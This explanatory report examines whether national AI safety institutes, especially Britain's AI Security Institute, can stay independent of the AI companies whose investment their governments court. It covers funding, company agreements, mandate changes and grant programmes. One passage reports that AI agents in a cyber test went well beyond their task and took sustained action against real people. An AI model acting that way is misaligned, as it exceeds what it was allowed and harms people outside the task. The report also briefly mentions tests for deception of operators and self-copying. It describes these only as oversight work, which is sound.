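# National AI safety institutes as industrial policy, and their independence from the firms they test

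## What AI safety institutes do and what could compromise them

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain announced the first in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same month. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and others followed. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) says that before Bletchley, governments normally learned about a new model's risks from a briefing by the company that made it. At the summit, the companies taking part committed to independent testing of their latest models.

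The names of these bodies keep changing. Britain's institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025, although the British institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) uses a newer name for it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network that links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

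The governments that run these institutes also want AI companies to open offices, hire people and build data centres in their countries. These are often the same companies that the institutes test, which raises the worry that governments' efforts to attract them will make the testing less rigorous.

### From receiving a model to reporting on it

In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it. The institutes focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The process starts with the developer's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It therefore relies on voluntary access, which means it tests what companies agree to show it.

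The testers then choose what to look for. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers listed four areas for early tests:

- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make a biological or chemical weapon;
- what it might do to society, for instance through bias or manipulation;
- how well its safeguards hold up against people trying to break them;
- whether it has abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that could lead to humans losing control of it.

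Running the tests also carries risks. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had gone well beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October it was able to resume most of its work, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs tests, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

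Interpreting the results also takes judgement. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been prompted badly or tested too briefly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from several earlier studies that evaluators outside government face very short deadlines and have limited access to model details. Government testing can also move quickly. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. UK AISI released its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

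The last step is reporting the findings. Developers use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and the institute tests models again after release. The public may not see all the results, because the founding paper commits the institute only to sharing them "as appropriate". Under the same paper, the tests are not pass/fail, and the institute will not call any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

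### Why most institutes are not regulators

The British government said in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) finds that the American and Japanese institutes are not regulators either, and gives reasons for the choice. A body that issues binding orders needs procedures that slow it down, and it attracts political fights. A small technical team without such powers can hire quickly and keep up with the field, and companies may be more willing to talk to it.

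*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, treats the European Union's AI Office as an outlier because it both acts as the EU's institute and enforces the EU's AI Act. Britain is still debating whether to legislate. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A month later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

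An institute can have leverage even when companies give it access voluntarily. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because they fear stronger measures if they refuse. If that is right, a government can weaken its own institute by promising investors that no AI law is coming.

### What a host country hopes to gain

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up or attract a chosen industry. In her introduction to the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays critical of such policies, Amba Kak lists direct investment, tax credits, public-private ventures and competition policy as tools of industrial policy. She also observes that governments that support the industry often regulate it lightly.

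Some of the prizes are physical. When the British government put close to $1.5 billion into computing capacity, Microsoft pledged nearly double that for its own AI infrastructure in the country. Company offices bring skilled staff, some of whom may later start firms nearby. Then there is AI assurance, the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British assurance sector with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and they cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. (That is a government's forecast for a sector it is trying to grow, so some discount is in order.)

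A safety institute can also give a country diplomatic standing, even if the country has no frontier developer of its own, though the value of that standing is harder to estimate. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and Britain now coordinates the international network.

Ministers have been open about the connection between testing and growth. The British founding paper presents the institute as a way to make the country "a global hub for safety research" and to speed the adoption of AI. When the network changed its name, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* tied public trust in AI to adoption, jobs and new business. This is not improper, since people buy more of what they trust, but it can leave one body with a dual mandate to promote an industry and to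 check it. The institutes' positions within government add to the pressure to promote the industry. UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American institute to the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one to an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

### Independence, from firms and from ministers

An institute can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so a yes-or-no verdict on its independence is of little use. Five points cover most of what matters, and either a company or a minister may have influence over the institute on each of them.

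| Point | What to ask | A firm's possible hold | A minister's possible hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Who sets the institute's task, and who can change it? | Lobbying for a task that suits it | Rewriting the task |
| Access | Who decides which models testers see, how fully and for how long? | Refusing, delaying or narrowing access | Declining to legislate for a right of access |
| Money | Who pays for staff and computing? | Grants, free use of models or computers | The budget |
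| People | Where do staff come from, and where do they go next? | Secondments and job offers | Choosing the leadership |
| Publication | Who decides what comes out, and when? | Confidentiality terms | Holding back or delaying a report |

Kalkar and colleagues argue that in AI evaluation generally, the frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. A state institute is free of some of this control. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, and it does not rely on fees from the companies it tests. But it depends on them for access almost as much as a private evaluator does.

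Public funding makes the institutes dependent on government. UK AISI is a directorate of its parent department, without the protection of a separate legal status, and in 2023 the government made its funding to the end of the decade conditional on a continuing need. The American institute had $10 million for 2024/25, and its funding depends on yearly decisions in Congress. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government may have lowered the risk of capture by private interests, compared with a body set up by industry. That seems right as long as ministers and companies want different things. When ministers badly want the companies' investment, their control over the institute gives the companies a way to influence it.

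### How economic hopes could soften a tester

Capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule is worth a great deal to the few firms it benefits, so they organise to get it. The cost is spread over millions of people, each of whom loses too little to oppose it. Stigler therefore expected that industries would generally get the regulation they wanted and that it would be run for their benefit.

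Safety institutes do not hand out subsidies, control prices or limit new competitors, but a developer that captured one could still gain a favourable assessment or silence about its problems. It could also avoid legislation. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that voluntary cooperation reduces the appetite for effective regulation. Matt Davies, in the AI Now Institute's collection, warns that UK AISI could end up providing voluntary services to large incumbent companies.

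Later writers added a form of capture that doesn't depend on officials gaining anything. The legal scholar James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that officials may side with an industry because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles.

The most direct pressure on a safety institute comes from a company's freedom to invest elsewhere. Suppose testers find that a new model's safeguards fail easily in the same month that its maker is choosing a country for a data centre. The company need not threaten anyone. In Britain, the department that houses the institute is also responsible for strengthening the country's AI capabilities, so its officials would recognise the awkward timing themselves. The testers may receive only a request to "check the wording again".

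The fear of losing access puts more direct pressure on an institute, because losing it could threaten the institute's survival. Testers who cannot see new models have little to report, and UK AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American nonprofits. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and it took 17 days to restore access. That dispute had nothing to do with a harsh report, but it showed how quickly access can stop. Kalkar and colleagues describe how evaluators who need repeat business from a company drift towards lenient findings, and a public tester's need for continued access can have the same effect.

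Gifts in kind are a milder threat to an institute's independence. A company can lend staff, offer free computing or join a research project, and the institute may do better science as a result. In 2023 the British government thanked the companies that had offered to second staff to its new institute. Such gifts become a problem once a team has built its work around a resource that the company can withdraw.

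Job prospects can influence individual testers. Government pays less than the companies do, and someone testing a developer's model this year may apply for a job there next year. The effect on testing is not obvious. Finding a flaw that everyone else missed helps a tester's job application more than a reputation for leniency does, so testers may still have a strong incentive to find problems. They have less incentive to embarrass a future employer in public.

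A shared outlook can compromise evaluators even when they have no incentive to favor the companies they test. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who know the same people and hold similar views about what makes AI dangerous. UK AISI recruits from industry, as well as from universities and nonprofits, because much of the expertise is there. These recruits may be far from complacent, and some joined government because AI frightened them. Their shared outlook is more likely to affect what they test for, since they may test hard for the dangers developers already talk about and not think to look for others.

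Finally, a minister who has just announced an investment does not want the department's own institute to publish a damaging report on the investor. Some alarming findings are welcome, however. A report that a model has formidable hacking skills makes the institute look vital, and may even make the developer look good by confirming that its product is as powerful as advertised. A report that the safeguards are poor, or that the company described its own tests misleadingly, has no such benefit for the company. If economic hopes do make an institute more lenient, the leniency should show in what it reports about safeguards and about companies' descriptions of their own tests.

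### The value of a strict reputation

However, the host country has a good economic reason to want strict testing, because it offers companies credibility. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created UK AISI, has argued that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar argument, proposing outside checks that would give even people who distrust AI companies grounds for confidence. Approval from a tester known to be soft would be worth little to a bank or a hospital deciding whether to use a model, and so not much to the developer either. A national assurance industry that relied on the institute's reputation would also suffer. There is some anecdotal support for this, as some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work.

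However, the argument depends on someone discovering that the tester was lenient, and on decision-makers caring about a loss that may arrive years later. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these two conditions matter.

Say a company is considering a data centre worth £400 million to the host country. The institute has found a serious weakness in the company's new model, and officials guess that publishing it would raise the chance of losing the data centre by ten percentage points. The expected cost of an honest report is then 0.10 × £400 million, or £40 million. Say also that the institute's reputation is worth £300 million to the country. In general, softening the report pays when

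extra chance of losing the investment × its value > chance of being found out × reputation lost.

If the institute falsely declares the safeguards strong, outsiders will be able to test them as soon as the model is public. Assuming a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is £150 million, far more than the £40 million at stake, so the institute is better off reporting honestly.

If the institute instead says nothing false but leaves the weakness out of its public report, the chance of discovery might be 5%. Exposure would also do less damage, perhaps £100 million, because the institute could plead confidentiality. The expected loss is then £5 million, so omission looks worthwhile. With the same stakes, it would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of discovery passed 40%.

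A short time horizon strengthens the incentive to mislead. A minister who expects to leave office before any scandal breaks, and so counts only a quarter of the damage to reputation, would put the expected loss from outright false praise at £37.50 million. At that figure, even lying appears slightly worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out the harm that an unreported weakness might do to the public, which ought to matter more than anything else in it.

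Quietly omitting a finding is also tempting because the institute can tell the company privately, the company can fix the flaw, and everyone involved can feel that the system worked. Some details do have to stay secret, since publishing a method for defeating a safeguard would teach others to use it. And because the tests don't produce a pass or fail result, readers won't notice a missing verdict. Omission can also take the form of a test that nobody schedules or a report that comes out after the launch.

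Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a gap exists for security or commercial reasons. This is hardest to judge for biological, chemical and other national security risks, because the British government justified having an institute partly by arguing that only governments hold the sensitive knowledge needed to test for them.

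## United Kingdom: a safety institute and a plan for growth

Britain set up its institute in a few months in 2023. Ministers presented it to the public as protection against a dangerous technology, and to AI companies as a reason to choose Britain.

### A safety pitch to investors

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), on 12 June, Rishi Sunak presented AI safety as part of Britain's offer to technology founders and investors. He told them they should pick Britain for its leadership, by which he meant a government that understood what they were trying to do. He pointed to tax policy, visas and easier stock-market listings before turning to AI safety.

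Sunak wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He promised £100 million for an expert taskforce, which he said was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early or priority access to their models for safety research. The access that UK AISI depends on therefore began as a voluntary commitment, which Sunak announced as prime minister while asking the industry to invest.

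The government soon dropped the word "regulation", and when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, ministers stressed that it would not regulate anyone. The institute's founding paper gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. In the same paper, ministers promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" and said they expected the institute to deepen Britain's stake in a strategically important technology.

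The House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, about this combination on 28 November 2023 (transcript, *Large language models*, 2023). Its chair, Baroness Stowell, had noticed that the government's March policy paper was mostly about opportunity, while everything since the taskforce began had been about risk. She asked whether the strategy was to make Britain a hub for safety or to capitalise on the opportunities.

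Camrose replied that this might be "a false dichotomy". He argued that people would adopt AI only if it was safe and deserved their trust, so safety was a precondition for innovation. When Stowell pressed him, he conceded that the March paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, in tone if not in substance.

His answer is reasonable as a claim about the long run, but it is less helpful to an official who has to deal with a bad test result and an investment announcement in the same week.

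The Bishop of Leeds then asked whether the institute employed any ethicists. Camrose did not know, but one of his officials, Sam Cannicott, said the institute would test for harms to society, such as manipulation, and would need ethicists for that. Just over a year later, ministers removed part of that work from the institute's remit.

### The Action Plan

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 made growth its main aim. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, published it in January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Ministers told Parliament that Britain had led the world on AI safety and now had a responsibility to lead on the opportunities.

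Clifford's plan is industrial policy of an unusually frank kind. He wanted Britain to be "the best state partner" for companies building frontier AI and to have national champions of its own. That, he wrote, would take something closer to Japan's trade and industry ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s than to the invisible hand of the market. Two of his proposals come up again in the agreements with AI companies:

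- AI Growth Zones, places where data-centre builders would get faster planning approval and help with power supplies;
- UK Sovereign AI, a government unit that would invest in AI companies, form joint ventures with them, find them sites and persuade founders to move to Britain. In return Britain would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

In the plan, Clifford recommended that the government keep funding and expanding UK AISI. He listed it among the country's strengths, alongside the London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and saw it as a growing source of international influence. As part of the growth agenda, he also recommended that the government copy UK AISI's success in recruiting top researchers and expand one of the institute's grant programmes to help pay for new assurance tools.

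His recommendation on regulation matters more for the institute's independence. Clifford urged ministers to say quickly how they would regulate frontier models. He added that a top priority of any such rules should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that UK AISI had built. This is understandable, since a clumsy law could wreck an arrangement that was working. But much of that trust and collaboration is with the developers whom the law would regulate. If ministers follow his advice, a developer's displeasure with a bill becomes a respectable argument against it, because the institute might lose access.

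DSIT's plan also recommended that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in its sector. The recommendation would not apply to UK AISI, but it indicates what sort of public body Clifford thought the country needed.

### A new name and a narrower remit

Kyle renamed the institute a month later, on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the AI Security Institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence scientists and the intelligence community.

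Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, its actual testing probably changed less than its stated aims did.

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He told her that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through its work on AI assurance and a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The scheme awarded a little over £500,000 to four teams and closed in March 2025, the month after his letter, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

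Kyle asked more of the institute in other respects. He told Onwurah he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from, including open models, which anyone can download. He also warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

### Three agreements with AI companies

When the government announced the new name, it also announced a deal with Anthropic, negotiated by the Sovereign AI unit. The government said it would seek similar agreements, and OpenAI signed one in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December. All three are memoranda of understanding, which set out what the parties intend to do but are not enforceable in court.

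| | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety research | Continue existing research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | Possibly expand work with UK AISI, including a new programme for sharing technical information | Give UK AISI priority technical access to frontier models; do joint research; share signs that AI progress is accelerating |
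| Public services | Explore tools that help people find government information and services online | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum |
| Investment and industry | Explore support for start-ups and universities, and secure supply chains for AI | Explore taking part in AI Growth Zones and building research infrastructure | Support new automated laboratories; give British scientists priority access to research models |
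| Money | No sum | No sum | No sum, and an explicit statement that the text creates no financial commitments |

The three memoranda differ considerably on testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues an existing research partnership. Most of the passage on testing in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers things that the collaboration "may include". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the firmest wording. It runs for 36 months and has DeepMind providing priority access. DeepMind signed a separate research agreement with the institute at the same time. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presents that agreement as part of the company's wider collaboration with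 the British government.

None of the three agreements gives UK AISI a right to test a model before release, guarantees it a minimum time for testing, or settles what it may publish. They don't restrict the institute's testing or reporting either. But each agreement combines testing with sales and investment, and in each case the minister responsible for the institute was also responsible for the whole relationship with the company. A company unhappy about a report could respond by slowing its work on other projects in the agreement.

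In public services, the agreements have produced a tool that people can use. Anthropic describes an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, as one of the first major outcomes of its agreement. The assistant runs on Anthropic's model, Claude, and initially serves job seekers, advising them on careers and directing them to training and support. Anthropic's engineers work on it with civil servants at the Government Digital Service, and the stated goal is for the government to be able to maintain it alone.

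This makes the British state a customer of a company that it tests. A government that offers Claude to job seekers has good reason to want to know about its flaws, but it also has reason to hope that nobody publishes them after launch. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a related worry, that officials who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may favour the company in policy. The article also noted that the OpenAI deal is not binding, so the government could still choose Claude.

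Of the three texts, only DeepMind's mentions conflicts of interest. Under its terms, taking part should neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict in future procurement. Officials evidently saw that a supplier which helps design a service might later bid to provide it. They wrote no equivalent clause for testing, where the government hopes to attract a company's laboratories and is also meant to judge its models.

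### Promises of investment, and what came of them

The agreements express hopes for offices and data centres but commit no money to them. OpenAI opened its first international office in London in 2023, before it signed anything, and had more than 100 staff there by July 2025, according to TechMarketView's *OpenAI and UK Gov sign new strategic partnership* (2025). That month, OpenAI said it was willing to explore investing in data centres and other infrastructure, and announced this as a partnership "to deliver AI-driven growth" (OpenAI, 2025).

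Google DeepMind (2025) promised to open its first automated laboratory in Britain during 2026, where a research team would supervise robots as they made and tested new materials. DeepMind already had its headquarters in London and was unlikely to leave Britain, so the laboratory would expand its existing presence there.

In its press release on the DeepMind agreement, DSIT (2025) said a technology pact between Britain and the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November 2025 alone. That figure can't be used to measure what the three agreements brought in, because it covers the whole sector and counts money that companies had committed rather than spent. DSIT also said only that the pact had helped, so some of the projects might have gone ahead without it.

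The pact concerns policy as well as money. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which sets out its terms, the two governments agree to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to promote exports of their AI. DeepMind's agreement commits the company to supporting the pact. A British minister who wanted a stricter testing law would therefore have to explain to Washington, as well as to the companies, how the law fitted with the pact.

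OpenAI and Anthropic eventually named a sum in October 2026, when they offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new government biosecurity laboratory. The credits provide access to a product and do not fund offices or data centres.

Vague promises may give companies more influence than firm ones. A company that is still "exploring" a data centre can stop at any time, so ministers have to keep it interested, whereas a company that has begun building one cannot easily pull out.

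### Turning trust into an industry

The government also hopes to earn money from checking AI. According to its September 2025 roadmap, the British assurance market has more than 524 companies. Relative to the size of the economy, the market is larger than those in the US, Germany or France. The government thinks it could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. That would take growth of about 30% a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a similar forecast in which the market reaches that size by 2030, which would require much faster growth.

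According to the roadmap, buyers can't yet tell good assurance from bad, and no officially accredited body issues the existing certificates of competence. Officials cite a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves do harm.

Officials considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting whole firms. The government chose to start with people, and asked a consortium to write a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills before any certification scheme begins. It also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance tools, due to open in spring 2026. The roadmap links access to foreign markets to the other two options, because both rest on international technical standards. Officials judged the market too immature for either, so the export industry will have to wait for the standards.

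UK AISI has a small role in the roadmap. Officials note that it studies the security risks of advanced AI, not assurance at every stage from developer to user. They also mention an experiment in which the institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an outsider can evaluate a model without the developer revealing its secrets. If the method works at scale, it would weaken one of the usual excuses for refusing access.

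By June 2026 the institute's role had grown. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by the technology trade association techUK, describes UK AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, as anchoring the consortium's work on innovation and measurement. techUK leads the industry advisory group. There is nothing wrong with an industry group advising on its own industry, but the institute is now part of a project whose success ministers will judge by how much the market grows, and companies can expand that market quickly by selling reassurance.

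### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026. Science and innovation went to the business department and digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to another department (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

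According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved with it. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to drive the overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" that AI holds for growth.

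This is a mixed result for the institute's independence. It no longer shares a department with the officials who support innovative firms, which removes one source of pressure. But it now shares one with the officials responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, who need working relationships with the companies that supply it. The institute is also closer to the prime minister, which could protect it if a business minister wanted to avoid controversy, but not if the prime minister did.

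Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then stepped back for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. Having one person who understood both the tests and the politics was probably very useful to the government, and may well have won the institute a hearing it wouldn't otherwise have had. It also meant that a senior figure in testing the companies' models had helped create the zones meant to attract their data centres.

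The institute's budget has held up well through all this. Camrose told the Lords in 2023 that the government had committed £400 million for the rest of the decade, mostly for people, with the rest for computing and secure premises. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £60 million, half the institute's increase, for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

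The increase in funding is evidence against the idea that a government keen on growth will underfund its testers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Ministers were under pressure to act, but the Treasury still argued for the spending partly as a way to encourage investment, saying that managing the risks would give investors and innovators the confidence to build in Britain.

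### Did the mandate narrow to suit industry?

The government's argument that trust in AI brings adoption and growth has hardly changed since Camrose made it. In his statement on the institute's new name, Kyle told Parliament that none of the hoped-for prosperity was possible unless Britain could reduce the risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). If the argument is right, the sums involved are large. Clifford's plan projects that AI adoption will add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, but the figure comes from a study called *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, which is not a fully impartial source.

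The weakest link is between the institute's tests and customers' decisions to buy. A hospital manager choosing a diagnostic tool wants to know whether it works, and whether it works worse for some patients than for others. Learning that the underlying model is bad at designing pathogens is welcome but doesn't answer either question. If lack of trust holds adoption back, bias is among the most commercially important risks, yet ministers removed it from the institute's focus. They said that assurance would cover it, but seven months later they conceded in their own roadmap that the quality of assurance was unclear.

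Critics saw the change as a retreat. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope, and feared that a range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took the new name as a sign that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth. The timing supports the critics, because the new name came a month after a plan for growth and on the same day as a partnership with a company the institute tests. Kyle also said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

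Yet the risks that ministers kept on the list are an odd choice if they aimed to please frontier developers. A finding that a model helps people make weapons, or that it evades its operators' control, could delay a release, whereas a finding of bias rarely would. The mention of freedom of speech suggests that ministers were addressing the new administration in Washington, which was hostile to much of the work on bias. The list may still suit developers, since it keeps to dangers that they already discuss in public.

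On balance, the renaming looks more like a political choice by ministers than capture by companies. How easily they made the change may matter more for the institute's independence than why they made it. Kyle changed the remit with a press release and told the relevant parliamentary committee ten days later.

By autumn 2026 ministers had become blunter with the companies. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", though he then had no law to stop a release. The announcement also described AI verification, the checking of developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems, as an emerging field in which Britain was well placed to lead.

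## United Kingdom: company money and company people in public safety research

In autumn 2026, two AI developers offered a new government-backed laboratory in-kind support worth up to £200 million, at a time when ministers were warning them and other developers not to release systems they could not control. Some of the companies that UK AISI tests had already contributed money to a research fund that the institute runs, and in September Anthropic hired the man who wrote the government's AI plan. The companies' contributions do not pay for UK AISI's own testing, which is publicly funded, so any effect on its findings would have to be indirect.

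### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants two broad questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and how to design one that doesn't try. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

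The fund opened with £15 million. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for start-ups, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other founding backers included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply computing.

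OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when new pledges brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not state Microsoft's share.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and that those ideas may turn out to matter if today's leading methods stop working. That is a good reason to fund them, though OpenAI can also expect to use whatever they find. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the sums going into AI development. The relationship is also lopsided, because OpenAI provides a fifth of the fund's money but would hardly notice if it stopped giving.

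More than 800 grant applications arrived from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI's researchers helped cut them to 101, then spent a few weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the revised proposals, and a selection board made the final choice of 60 projects to fund. Officials said in the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they kept the researchers who had coached applicants off the panel and considered conflicts of interest from the first stage.

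This process seems sensible, but the guidance also lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and does not limit how much those scores count. Funders can also reserve their money for a particular purpose. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, says the Canadian institute's contribution of up to $1 million is specifically for Canadian research. A company could presumably reserve its money for the topics it prefers, although there is no evidence that any company did.

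OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection process and only paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing supports this, because the institute announced OpenAI's support together with the winners. Anthropic and AWS can't make the same argument because they joined before anyone had applied.

The fund also has an advisory board to guide its research focus, and some advisers have ties to developers or applicants. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first grants. Alignment is a small field, and a fund that excluded everyone with such ties would struggle to find good advisers. Publishing who stepped aside from which decisions would still help.

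The AI Security Institute told grant applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and on who was paying for it, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it and can pass that licence to others. The grants pay for new methods, not verdicts on particular products, so restrictions set by a company matter less here than in a contract to test that company's model, where they would be alarming.

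The government promised a second round for summer 2026. The AI Security Institute later said on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. So far, company money has paid for part of one round of research, and the institute has not come to rely on it from year to year.

### A laboratory that runs on its donors' models

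The second arrangement is much bigger. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out who is giving what:

- The government is putting in £100 million.
- OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models.
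- Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will share its models and expertise.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit, separate from UK AISI. It will use its donors' models for biological research, while UK AISI remains responsible for testing those models for danger.

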